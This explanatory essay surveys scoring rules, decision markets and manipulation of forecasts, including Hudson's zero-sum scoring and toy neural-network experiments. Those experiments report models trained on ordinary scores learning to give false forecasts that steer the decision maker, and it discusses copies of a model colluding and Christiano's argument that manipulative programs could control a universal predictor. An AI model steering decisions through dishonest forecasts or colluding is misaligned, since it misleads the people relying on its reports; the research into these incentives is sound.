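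Dishonest forecasts can lead to deaths. In another of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. An expert who gives a single forecast scores best by saying exactly 70%, which leaves these patients without the care. If the unit asks for conditional forecasts, the expert scores best by predicting a 90% risk without the extra care and an even higher risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, and 90% of the patients die, as the expert predicted.

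Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which run one prediction market for each action and cancel all trades about the actions not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that uses one to choose between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because the solar trade is cancelled. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader can expect to earn 2/9 from the solar correction under the quadratic score.

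In these examples, the forecast for the action taken is accurate. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail to ensure even this. For practically any rule under which some events are easier to predict than others, they construct a way of reacting to forecasts that gives the forecaster the best expected score for misreporting the chances under the action taken. The decision maker takes the easy-to-predict action only if the forecast for it is slightly wrong, and the forecaster accepts a small penalty for inaccuracy in order to be scored on the easier question. With the same 50% and 25% actions, one such reaction gives an expected Brier score of −0.25 for honesty and −0.21 for reporting 40% for both. If the decision maker picks an action at random a third of the time, the scores are −0.24 and −0.22, so lying still scores better. A sensible decision maker wouldn't react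 like this on purpose. But forecasts often influence decisions through committees, voters or software, and the theorem means that a good scoring rule alone cannot make up for a bad decision process.

### Taking every action sometimes

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to test every forecast with some probability. The expert gives a forecast for every action, and the decision maker then draws an action at random, choosing each action $a$ with probability $\varphi(a) > 0$. The expert receives an ordinary proper score for that action's forecast, divided by $\varphi(a)$. If an action with a 1% chance is drawn, its score is multiplied by 100, so each forecast's score has an expected weight of 1. In the example of Othman and Sandholm, the expert's expected score is the sum of the Brier scores for both actions, whatever the decision maker prefers. Reporting 20% for action 1 lowers that sum by 0.09.

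An expert can still gain by lying if the decision maker randomises but doesn't divide the score by the probability of the action taken. If the decision maker takes the better-looking action 99% of the time and uses the plain Brier score, the lie raises the expert's expected score from −0.25 to −0.19. Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts for all actions require both this division and a nonzero probability for every action.

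Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated learning agents that each held part of the information needed for a series of decisions. With payments of this kind, the agents learned to solve the problem. A bad action in a simulation harms nobody, but the intensive care unit would have to withhold care from some patients it believes it could save. A decision maker can make such cases rare, but this makes the payments larger and learning slower. If an action is chosen with probability one in 10,000, a model in training gets feedback on it about once in 10,000 decisions. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

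### Paying the expert in shares

A company could instead give its adviser a share of the profits. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its result. The decision maker then follows the recommendation. If the expert's pay rises in proportion to the decision maker's *utility*, a number that measures how good the outcome is, the expert wants to recommend the best action.

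The expert can also reveal how good the recommended action is by buying shares at a rising price. Suppose a company offers 100 shares that each pay $1 if a project succeeds. The first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. An expert who recommends a project with a 50% chance of success buys until the price reaches 50 cents and expects a profit of $12.25. Recommending a project with a 25% chance would bring an expected profit of only $3. The company can infer the chance of success from the number of shares bought, and the expert has no reason to recommend a project just because its outcome is easier to predict.

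Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a single expert who recommends an action can't be strictly motivated to reveal more about the action's result than its expected utility. If a rule rewarded describing one result more than another with the same expected utility, the expert would recommend the better-rewarded action even if its utility were slightly lower. The Brier score can strongly favor a bad action for this reason. Suppose the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action leads to certain failure. Under the multi-outcome version of the score, where higher is better, an honest expert scores 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

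When several experts advise on the same decision, similar limits apply in most cases. No expert may hold a position that profits if the project fails, which rules out the short-selling that ordinary markets allow. The decision maker also can't pay experts according to how much their reports change the forecast, so an expert whose information turns out to be useless still expects some pay. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's share in advance, based on how valuable their information is likely to be.

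Boeken and colleagues show how to recover more than the expected utility when no two actions have nearly equal expected utility. Suppose utility and some strictly proper score both run from 0 to 1, and the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than $\Delta$. The expert receives the utility plus $\Delta$ times the score. The added payment is too small to make a worse action attractive, but it makes an honest forecast strictly best for the action taken. The impossibility proof still holds because it concerns rules that work however close the actions are. If two actions might differ by only 0.001, the reward for accuracy has to be just as small.

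All these schemes require the decision maker to measure utility after the fact. Hudson objects that utility is often hard to specify, and that an outcome could change what the decision maker wants or can truthfully report. For example, an adviser rewarded in proportion to a customer's reported satisfaction gains if the customer becomes easier to please.

### Charging only for inaccuracy

The Brier score penalises forecasters for an event's own uncertainty as well as for their inaccuracy, which makes predictable actions attractive to them. Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only the inaccuracy, measured by the *divergence* $(p-q)^2$, where $p$ is the reported probability and $q$ is the real one.

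The decision maker doesn't know $q$, but can estimate the divergence from repeated cases. If an action follows the same forecast $n$ times and leads to the good outcome in a fraction $\hat p$ of them, the charge is

$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The subtraction corrects for chance. If there are two cases and the forecast and real probability are both 50%, the charge is 0.25 when the cases end alike and −0.25 when they don't. The two results are equally likely, so the average charge is zero, as it should be for a perfect forecast. Even a very noisy estimate is acceptable, because a forecaster who maximises expected pay cares only about its average. If several actions occur, the decision maker averages the charges over all cases.

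The formula needs at least two cases of each action that occurs, so it suits a hospital policy better than a decision to go to war. In Othman and Sandholm's example, reporting 20% for action 1 no longer brings a gain, but it doesn't bring a loss either, because an honest expert expects a charge of zero for either action. The table gives the expert's expected pay under each scheme.

| Payment | Honest forecasts | 20% for action 1 |
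|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Brier score divided by the action's probability, random choice | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| Utility (1 for the good outcome, 0 otherwise) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Utility plus 0.2 × (1 + Brier score) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Minus the divergence | 0 | 0 |

### Setting predictors against each other

A rival can give the expert a reason not to lie. Hudson's *zero-sum scoring* pays each of $n$ predictors their own score minus the average score of the others. If the decision maker takes action $a$ and outcome $o$ follows, predictor $i$ receives

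$$S_i = s(p_{i,a},o) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_{j,a},o),$$

where $p_{i,a}$ is that predictor's forecast for action $a$ and $s$ is any symmetric, strictly proper score. A more predictable action raises everybody's score equally if all the forecasts are accurate, so nobody gains from steering towards it.

The decision maker combines the forecasts *optimistically*, judging each action by its most favourable forecast and taking the action whose most favourable forecast is best. Suppose predictors A and B both know the probabilities in the 50% and 25% example and receive zero-sum logarithmic scores.

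| Forecasts | Action taken | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 20% for action 1, B is honest | 1 | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both report 20% for action 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A reports 60% for action 2, B is honest | 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

A and B lose nothing by telling the shared lie in the third row, but it isn't stable. If either of them switches to the truth about action 1, the decision maker takes that action, and the one who switched gains 0.22 from the other's error.

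Hudson proves that the same thing happens with any number of actions, outcomes and predictors, provided there are at least two predictors and all of them know the true probabilities. The proof concerns Nash equilibria, where no predictor can gain by being the only one to change its forecast.

1. *Every predictor's expected score is zero in equilibrium.* A predictor who tells the truth about every action can't expect to score below the others, whichever action follows. Each can therefore secure at least zero, and since the scores add up to zero, nobody can have more.
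2. *No forecast is better than the truth about the best action.* Suppose one is. The decision maker then takes some action because of an exaggerated forecast. Another predictor can report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because only the most favourable forecast counts. This predictor would score above zero at the exaggerator's expense, which contradicts step 1.
3. *Nobody understates the best action.* Suppose somebody does. Another predictor can report the truth about it, and the decision maker will take it, since by step 2 no other forecast looks better. The honest predictor again scores above zero, which is impossible in equilibrium.

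In equilibrium, every predictor is accurate about the best action, and the decision maker takes it. Universal honesty is always an equilibrium, because no predictor can beat honest rivals. The decision maker only needs a consistent ranking of the forecasts, so nobody has to assign numbers to outcomes.

A uniqueness theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule that guarantees this for every such ranking must have the zero-sum form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other predictors' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

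The theorem doesn't cover schemes that give predictors different jobs. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which one expert knows the best action and another knows the probabilities of its results. The decision maker follows the first expert's recommendation and pays that expert in proportion to utility. The second expert has no influence on the choice, so can safely be given an ordinary Brier score. This works even though the experts know different things, but the decision maker has to measure utility. Zero-sum scoring instead requires comparing forecasts, which may be harder than judging a single result if the forecasts are long and complicated.

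### Averages and untaken actions

A decision maker may not want to rely only on the most favourable forecast. With two predictors, averaging the forecasts works just as well if the decision maker maximises expected utility or has similarly regular preferences. With three or more predictors, however, averaging may not stop them all from giving the same false forecast.

Suppose action 1 succeeds with probability 70% and action 2 with probability 60%, but all three predictors report 0% for action 1 and the true 60% for action 2. Even if one predictor challenges the lie by reporting 100% for action 1 and 0% for action 2, the averages are 33% and 40%. The decision maker still takes action 2, and the challenger loses points for the false 0%. With two predictors, a challenger who reports 70% and 0% changes the averages to 35% and 30%, so the decision maker takes action 1 and the challenger wins.

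Hudson points out that averaging works for any number of predictors if they can form coalitions, since two challengers together could expose the third in this example. The decision maker can also pick one predictor at random and take the action that looks best under its forecasts. A lone challenger then has a one-in-three chance of determining the action, which is enough to make the challenge profitable.

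Forecasts for untaken actions may still be false in equilibrium, within limits. Suppose B reports 0% for the 25% action in the earlier example. Under the logarithmic score, A can report 51% for that action, which leads the decision maker to take it. A's expected penalty is then far smaller than B's, which is infinite because B reported 0%. Under the Brier score, A's squared error would be slightly larger than B's, so B's false forecast could remain in equilibrium.

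If the decision maker wants accurate forecasts for other actions as well, zero-sum scoring lets them give up less than the scheme of Chen and colleagues does. They can randomise over only those actions that would be acceptable if the truth were known, without risking a catastrophic one. Alternatively, they can take an action on which the predictors disagree whenever there is one. In theory, this makes honesty strictly best for every action, but a slight error in one forecast is then enough to make the decision arbitrary.

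Describing the options in detail can produce a very long list. Hudson shows that the decision maker can split the list in half, ask which half is better, and repeat, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 actions. The decision maker can also ask a separate predictor which action the decision maker will choose, and then compare that action with all the rest in a single round.

### Training on a zero-sum score

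Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks. In each trial, eight numbers described the situation, and the decision maker chose among eight actions with eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities of the outcomes. The decision maker combined forecasts optimistically and was more likely to take actions that looked better, but did not always take the best-looking one. The training updates accounted for how the forecasts changed the decision, so an ordinary score directly rewarded steering the decision.

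Hudson compared this ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, the same model produced two different forecasts through *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network.

With ordinary training, the model became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off early. False forecasts reinforced themselves, because the worse the model predicted an action, the more it gained from keeping the decision maker away from that action. Both zero-sum versions kept improving on all three measures.

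The frozen copy gets the same score as the model for every action, so the difference between their scores is zero whatever the decision maker does. The model therefore gains nothing by changing the decision and can do better only by forecasting more accurately.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition against the frozen copy reduced the steering about as much as training that ignored the effect of forecasts on decisions. The dropout version reduced it faster and ended with better accuracy and higher utility. Hudson suspects that small disagreements helped because the more accurate model could score better by getting the disputed action chosen. Results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or compared more than two forecasts. The results are encouraging for a toy problem, but they come from nearly identical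 predictors with no stake in the outcome.

### Unequal knowledge and mistakes

The equilibrium proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, steering the decision can again improve a predictor's score. Suppose A and B both know that action 1 succeeds with probability 60%. A also knows that action 2 succeeds with probability 40%, but B believes and reports 10%. If A is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and both score zero.

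A can do better by reporting 61% for action 2. The decision maker then takes that action, and A's squared error of 0.044 is smaller than B's 0.090. A gains 0.046, while the decision maker's chance of success falls from 60% to 40%. A steers the decision maker to action 2 only because B is badly wrong about it. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for choosing easy questions, but it can encourage forecasters to choose questions their rival knows little about.

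Hudson lists unequal knowledge as an open problem but argues that it matters less if both predictors belong to the same model. The dropout experiments partly support this, since the model didn't become dishonest even though the two forecasts differed. But dropout produces small random differences, whereas A in the example has a lasting advantage that it could learn to exploit.

Honest mistakes also cause problems for the optimistic rule. Suppose ten actions all have a 50% chance of success, and two predictors make independent errors of typically about ten percentage points. The highest of their twenty forecasts will be around 69% on average, so the decision maker would expect a much higher chance of success than any action offers. If the actions did differ, the decision maker would tend to favour those that a predictor had overestimated. Averaging the two forecasts reduces this problem. Hudson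 notes that small errors still lead to nearly optimal choices under either rule.

The theorem describes equilibria but not how predictors reach one. Hudson replies that honesty is always an equilibrium, so predictors that start out honest have no reason to change. But training doesn't start with honest predictors, and so far the toy experiments are the main evidence that it produces them.

### Deals and outside stakes

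Zero-sum scoring makes side deals easier in one respect. With ordinary scores, a predictor who gives a false forecast for the action taken lowers its own expected score. Under zero-sum scoring, if all the predictors give the same false forecast, none of them loses any score, whatever the decision maker does. A single owner of both A and B could therefore steer every decision without lowering their combined score. With three or more predictors, some can even collude to raise their own scores by lowering the others', as in the collusion examples for weight updates.

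Separate owners would find such a deal harder to keep because, in the earlier example, each could collect 0.22 by betraying the other. Adding one honest, well-informed outsider also penalizes the shared lie, at least if the decision maker uses the optimistic rule.

Copies of one model are a special case. If two copies always give the same forecasts, both score zero whether or not those forecasts are true. Selecting whole pairs by score would therefore not favor accurate ones. The copies also have no incentive to be accurate if each assumes the other will match its report. Hudson's training avoids this by holding one forecast fixed while adjusting the other, so the model improves as if its rival's forecast would stay the same.

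Zero-sum scoring also assumes that predictors care only about their scores. Suppose that in the 50% and 25% example, someone offers A money if the decision maker takes action 2, B is honest, and the zero-sum payment is $100 times the Brier score. To get action 2 chosen, A must forecast slightly more than 50% for it, which costs A about $6.25 in expectation. A therefore gains by lying if the offer is clearly more than $6.25.

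## Forecasters who profit from the event or can bring it about

A predictor who is paid to get a certain action chosen has a reason to skew the forecast but no power over what happens afterwards. Other forecasters can change the outcome itself, as when an engineer who bets on whether a product will ship on time makes it ship late. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, distinguish *price manipulation*, where a trader distorts the forecast, from *outcome manipulation*, where a trader influences the event. Price manipulation makes a forecast wrong, so other traders can profit by correcting it. They lose that opportunity if a trader manipulates the outcome to match the forecast.

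A stake in the event does not always distort a forecast. A farmer who will lose $10,000 in a drought, and who can affect neither the weather nor anybody's decisions, faces the same loss whatever forecast he reports. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is therefore still best for him if he cares only about his average income. A risk-averse farmer would overstate the chance of drought, because the score then works as insurance. The serious problems arise when a forecaster's report can change a decision or the forecaster can change the event.

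### When it pays to change the event

Suppose a trader holds $n$ contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. Raising the event's probability by $d$ increases the expected payout by $n \times d$ dollars. If doing so costs the trader $k$, including the effort and the risk of punishment, it pays whenever

$$n\,d > k.$$

The price of the contracts does not appear, because the trader has already spent that money.

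Suppose the engineer holds 2,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the product is late, and planting a bug would raise the chance of a delay from 30% to 80%. The bug would increase the engineer's expected payout by $1,000. If the total cost of sabotage to the engineer, including the risk of losing the job, is equivalent to $400, the engineer gains by planting the bug. With a cap of 500 contracts per trader, the bug would add only $250 to the expected payout, so the engineer would not plant it. Any cap below $k/d$, the cost of sabotage divided by the increase in the probability of a delay, removes the incentive, and here that means a cap below 800 contracts.

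A cap should limit the possible payout rather than the amount spent. In the Paris temperature market, $119 bought contracts that would pay about $21,000 on a hot reading, at roughly half a cent each. The holder's expected payout rose by over $200 for each percentage point added to the chance of a hot reading, whether or not anybody tampered with the sensor. Unlikely events are dangerous because a trader needs little money to acquire a large $n$.

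Caps help less when $k$ is close to zero. The head of Coinbase needed only a few seconds to read out words that other people had bet on, so even ten contracts would have been reason enough to do it. A market on such an event would have to exclude the people who can decide the outcome. Traders can also get around a cap by opening several accounts or telling a friend the plan.

Both remedies can keep information out of the market. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) point out that trade limits, which Huang and Shoham had proposed against manipulators, may stop honest traders from revealing everything they know. Exclusion has a similar drawback, since a congressional staffer or a software engineer often knows more than the public because they have some influence over the result.

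### Markets whose traders decide the outcome

Ottaviani and Sørensen model a company that opens a market on whether a project will meet its deadline. The traders start with different opinions, receive some private information, and can each spend money to help or hinder the project. In equilibrium, optimists bet on success and then spend money to help the project, while pessimists bet on failure and then spend money to hinder it. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some of the money is wasted.

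The traders' manipulations partly cancel, and the remainder usually pushes the project's chances towards 50%. This is because manipulation in the model shifts the log odds, and a given shift changes a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. Suppose two equally risk-averse traders believe the chances are 40% and 10%, which makes the market price about 21%. An upward push of 0.1 in log odds raises the optimist's estimate by 2.4 percentage points, but an equal push downwards lowers the pessimist's by only 0.9. The optimist therefore has more to gain and pushes harder. When the price is above 50%, the pessimist has more to gain and pushes harder.

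The price stays informative in this model because it rises with the private evidence, which manipulation never completely outweighs. The company therefore gets a sensible forecast of the project's chances, but the market itself has changed those chances. The result relies on the simplifying assumptions that traders ignore their own effect on the price and that their willingness to take risks does not depend on their wealth. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect the price to be biased without the second assumption.

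Prices can become nearly uninformative when very few people decide the outcome. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study two players, Alice and Bob, who each have a private yes-or-no signal, for example about the quality of a course instructor. Alice trades first, then Bob, and then both vote. The contract pays the share of yes votes, so it is worth 0, ½ or 1. Trading uses a *market scoring rule*, under which anyone who changes the public forecast receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. There is a known probability that Bob doesn't trade, in which case he votes according to his signal.

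The forecast starts at 50%. If Alice raises it, she profits from a high result, so she will vote yes whatever her signal was. Bob can work this out, so he knows the result will be 100% if he votes yes and 50% if he votes no, and he can set the forecast to match. Under the quadratic score, his profit is the squared error he corrects, so he chooses the result further from Alice's forecast.

| Alice's forecast | Bob's vote | Value of the contract | Alice's profit | Bob's profit |
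|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | yes | 1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 75% | yes | 1 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 90% | no | ½ | −0.16 | 0.16 |

If Bob is sure to trade, Alice does best to stop at 75%, the highest forecast at which he will still vote with her. He is indifferent at exactly 75%, and in equilibrium he votes with her. They split the profit three to one without communicating. The final forecast is perfectly accurate, but it may be unrelated to either signal, and both players can vote yes even when both signals were no.

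Alice gives an informative forecast only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, give an example with the quadratic score in which Alice thinks Bob's signal is 75% likely to be yes. She switches from the collusive forecast of 75% to her real estimate of the average vote only when the chance that Bob won't trade exceeds 95.4%. With the logarithmic score, this threshold can be as low as 80%. Even then, Alice's vote can differ from her signal.

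Two voters are an extreme case, and Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives where each person has only a small effect on the result. But they describe a real platform, Augur, with a similar structure. Participants called reporters vote on what happened, and their votes determine which contracts pay. The reporters can also bet on the same markets.

Voting yes is no harder for Alice and Bob than voting no, so even a tiny trading profit can decide their votes. Di and colleagues study what changes when one action takes more effort than another. Two employees work on a project and trade on its success. In each round, both choose how hard to work and then report a forecast, and the project's chance of success depends on their total effort. If hard work is unpleasant, both slack, as they would without a market. If the company rewards hard work enough, both work hard. In either case they forecast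 honestly, provided the unpleasantness or reward lies within a certain range. Trading may change how they work and what they report only when effort makes no difference to them outside the market.

The inequality $nd > k$ helps explain this. Under a quadratic market scoring rule with a $100 scale, raising the forecast from 50% to 80% gives a trader the same stake in the outcome as 60 one-dollar contracts. If the project lasts four weeks and both employees matter equally, one week of hard work by one of them adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of success. That is worth $7.50 to the trader, so an ordinary wage or reprimand easily outweighs it. This reassurance applies only to small markets inside a company. Di and colleagues prove their result for two employees over two and four rounds, and assume that each employee thinks the other considers only the current round.

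### Payments that never reward harm

In 2003, the US Defense Department dropped a plan for prediction markets on policy questions after a public outcry, partly because critics feared that terrorists could profit from attacks. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) ask whether a client can design payments that never give a forecaster a reason to harm the client.

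Let $G(p)$ again be the expected payment for an honest report when the outcomes have probabilities $p$, and let $U(p)$ be the client's expected utility. Shi and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule meets the requirement exactly when

$$G(p) = g\bigl(U(p)\bigr)$$

for some function $g$ that is convex and never decreases. Convexity keeps the forecaster honest, as with any proper rule. Because $g$ never decreases, a forecaster who makes the client worse off cannot expect more money. The payment also has to be the same for any two sets of probabilities that the client values equally. If one of them paid more, then a set almost identical to it but slightly worse for the client would still pay more than the other, and the forecaster would have a reason to do harm.

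The Brier score fails this test. Suppose the company pays the engineer $100 times the Brier score, and the engineer believes that the product has an 80% chance of shipping on time. An honest report brings an expected −$16. Making sure that the product is late and reporting 0% brings $0, so sabotage is worth $16. Now add a bonus of $100 if the product ships on time. Honesty then brings an expected $64, and sabotage still brings $0. The expected payment for an honest report has become

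$$100\,p - 100\,p(1-p) = 100\,p^2,$$

which rises with the chance of success and is convex.

A smaller bonus would not be enough for every belief the engineer might hold. With a $50 bonus, an engineer who gives the project a 10% chance of success expects to lose $4 by being honest, but can get $0 by making failure certain. Under the logarithmic score, the bonus must grow ever larger as the chance of success approaches zero, so a company that uses this score must also set a minimum report above 0%.

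With more than two outcomes, the condition limits what the client can learn, because the expected payment depends only on the client's expected utility and the forecaster has no strict incentive to report anything beyond that number. Oesterheld and Conitzer found the same limit for experts who recommend an action. The client can ask for more detail if ruling out only some harmful actions is enough. Shi and colleagues show that when all the changes that would certainly harm the client point in broadly the same direction, adding fixed bonuses for particular outcomes can repair any scoring rule with bounded payments.

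The larger cost comes from having many forecasters. In an ordinary market scoring rule, each trader pays the score of the forecast they replace, so the client covers only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first one's, however many people trade. But this also cancels the bonus. If every score includes $100 for success, each trader both receives and pays that $100 when the project succeeds. If the current forecast is 80%, an engineer who ensures failure and changes the forecast to 0% therefore collects $64.

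The client therefore has to reward each forecaster separately. Shi and colleagues require that every forecaster be able to earn at least $c$ more by forecasting well than a fixed report would guarantee. An ordinary market with $n$ forecasters can achieve this for a total of $c$, but a scheme that never rewards harm may cost $n \times c$. For 50 employees and an incentive of $100 each, that is $5,000 instead of $100. The higher cost arises when everybody correctly predicts the client's favourite outcome.

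A company can budget for this subsidy because it knows how many employees it has, but a public market cannot, since people could join just to collect the money. A public market also has no single client. If some of its users want an event and others dread it, a payment that protects both groups must have the same expected value whatever the event's probability, so it cannot reward accuracy.

Even inside a company, the guarantee is only that the payments do not make sabotage more attractive. An engineer with a job offer from a competitor may still want the project to fail.

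### Compensating experts for decisions they dislike

When a forecaster cares about a decision but cannot affect the event, the client can cancel the outside stake. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. Suppose the forecaster in the mayor's town gets a $20 kickback if the ceremony moves to the banquet hall. If the mayor deducts $20 from the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony moves, the kickback no longer gives the forecaster a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster has this form.

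The forecaster might refuse a job that includes a deduction, so the mayor can instead pay $20 extra whenever the ceremony stays in the park. The difference in pay between the two decisions is the same, and the forecaster is never worse off than if the mayor had chosen the hall. In general, this guarantee can cost as much as the difference in value to the expert between their favourite and least favourite decisions. Boutilier therefore advises clients to look for experts whose interests are similar to their own or small by comparison, or to use employees who have to give a forecast anyway.

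The client must know how much each decision is worth to the expert, and in some cases how that value depends on the outcome. The expert needs to know much less, so the mayor can keep the 40% threshold secret and promise to adjust the payment for whichever decision follows.

Small mistakes about the forecaster's interests do little damage. If the kickback is really $21, the forecaster still has $1 to gain from a lie. Under a payment of $100 times the Brier score, misreporting by 10 percentage points costs the forecaster $1, so only a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is between 30% and 40% would lie. In that range the mayor is almost indifferent between the two places, so the wrong choice does little harm. Paying $400 times the Brier score would narrow the range to between 35% and 40%.

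Boutilier generalises this to a client who knows each of the expert's benefits only to within a range of width $\delta$. The expert can then gain at most $2\delta$ by lying, or at most $\delta$ if the client uses the same relative point in every range, such as the midpoint. The client can also save money by using a scoring rule with steep penalties only near the thresholds where a wrong decision would be costly.

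If the mayor doesn't know about the kickback, however, asking the forecaster would not reliably reveal its size, because a forecaster who overstates it gets more compensation. The cost also grows with the number of experts, much as in the scheme of Shi and colleagues. Boutilier finds that the subsidy rises in proportion to that number, apparently even when the experts all have the same interests.

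### Pushing a market price

A public prediction market cannot compensate traders for unknown interests, so it relies on other traders to correct a manipulated price. If an event has a 60% chance and a manipulator pushes the price of a $1 contract to 70 cents, anyone who bets against the event at that price can expect to make 10 cents per contract.

Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. In their model, other traders know that a manipulator may be present but not which price the manipulator wants. The manipulator's trades therefore act as random errors that informed traders can profit from. This makes information more valuable, so traders spend more on acquiring it, and the extra information can outweigh the added noise. The argument holds only if some traders can find out the truth and have enough money to act on it.

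Early laboratory experiments supported the optimists. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe two in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. In one, published by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter in 2006, some traders received extra money for a high median price. The other traders knew which way these traders would push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. In a later experiment, outside observers guessed which of two values an asset had. Manipulators earned a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed a target value, which was set without regard to the true one. The manipulators tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

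In both experiments, manipulators lost their own money on bad trades. Deck and colleagues removed this restraint. Eight traders dealt in an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private clue that was right two thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the market and divided a budget between the two possible values. In 16 of the 20 rounds of the manipulation treatment, a manipulator with plenty of cash also traded, knowing the true value and earning money only from what the forecasters put on the wrong value. These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine the traders' information and misled the forecasters. But they mainly affected completed trades, and the outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative.

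Deck and colleagues deliberately designed their experiment to favour the manipulators, and ran only one session of each treatment. Their result is most relevant to someone who would gain far more from changing a decision than they would lose by trading, such as a wealthy terrorist or a government.

Evidence from real markets used to suggest that the effects of manipulation wear off quickly. Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds disappeared within around 20 minutes. Historical attempts to manipulate election markets are hard to study because nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf ran an experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 US presidential election, but they placed only 15 bets in two related markets.

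Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to three groups. They bet the price up by 5 percentage points in one group, bet it down by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. Apart from chance, any lasting difference between the groups must come from these bets.

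| Time after the bets | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the gap that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Rasooly and Rozzi offer two explanations for this persistence. First, traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they do not bet enough to reverse the whole change. In a simulation with 11 traders of widely different opinions, the price returned only about 40% of the way, even though nobody had changed their mind. Second, real traders may treat the price as evidence. If they adopt it entirely as their own belief, the price does not return at all.

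Markets with more activity or independent information recovered faster. After a week, the gap was 4.9 points in markets with relatively high recent trading volume and 8.1 points in the others. It was 5.3 points where the forecasting platform Metaculus had the same question and 7.7 points where it did not, though that difference was only weakly significant. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, the gap had shrunk by 37% after a week, but the effect was still clear.

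These markets were small, averaging 27 traders. Manifold's users traded in a currency they could convert only into charitable donations, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market in which a 5-point change would have cost more than the equivalent of $2. They therefore repeated the test in 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, making 4-point changes that cost $15.72 on average. Prices again moved partway back, but they stayed higher in the markets where they had been raised than in those where they had been lowered on each of the six days with complete data.

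The lasting change was modest. Half of the 60-day gap is 2.8 points, and an error of that size adds only 0.0008 to a forecast's expected Brier loss. It matters mainly to someone who will act when the price crosses a threshold that it is already close to. But Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market, and a determined manipulator could keep betting. They expect a change of the same size might last longer in a very large market, because it would cost other traders more to reverse and because an expensive bet looks like it came from someone well informed.

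## The argument that a universal Bayesian mixture favours manipulators

Unlike traders and human forecasters, a hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has no stake in the outcome if it is a simple formula, such as a 90% chance of rain every day. But a mixture can include every possible computer program, and some programs compute worlds whose inhabitants have their own aims. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants might control the mixture's predictions just when somebody uses them for an important decision.

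### Every program is a hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff proposed this mixture in the 1960s. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes it as a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates. The mixture uses a programming language in which each program is a string of bits and no program is the beginning of another. Every program that prints bits is a hypothesis about the data, and a program $K$ bits long gets a prior weight of about $2^{-K}$, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A program 20 bits shorter than another therefore starts with $2^{20}$, or about a million, times its weight.

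The *Solomonoff prior* gives a string of data $x$ the total weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots}2^{-K(p)},$$

where $K(p)$ is the length of program $p$. Each program makes definite predictions, so it drops out at its first mistake, and the others keep their relative weights. Suppose programs of 100, 103 and 110 bits are the only ones that have matched all the data so far. If the shortest prints a 1 next and the other two print a 0, the mixture gives 1 a probability of about 89%.

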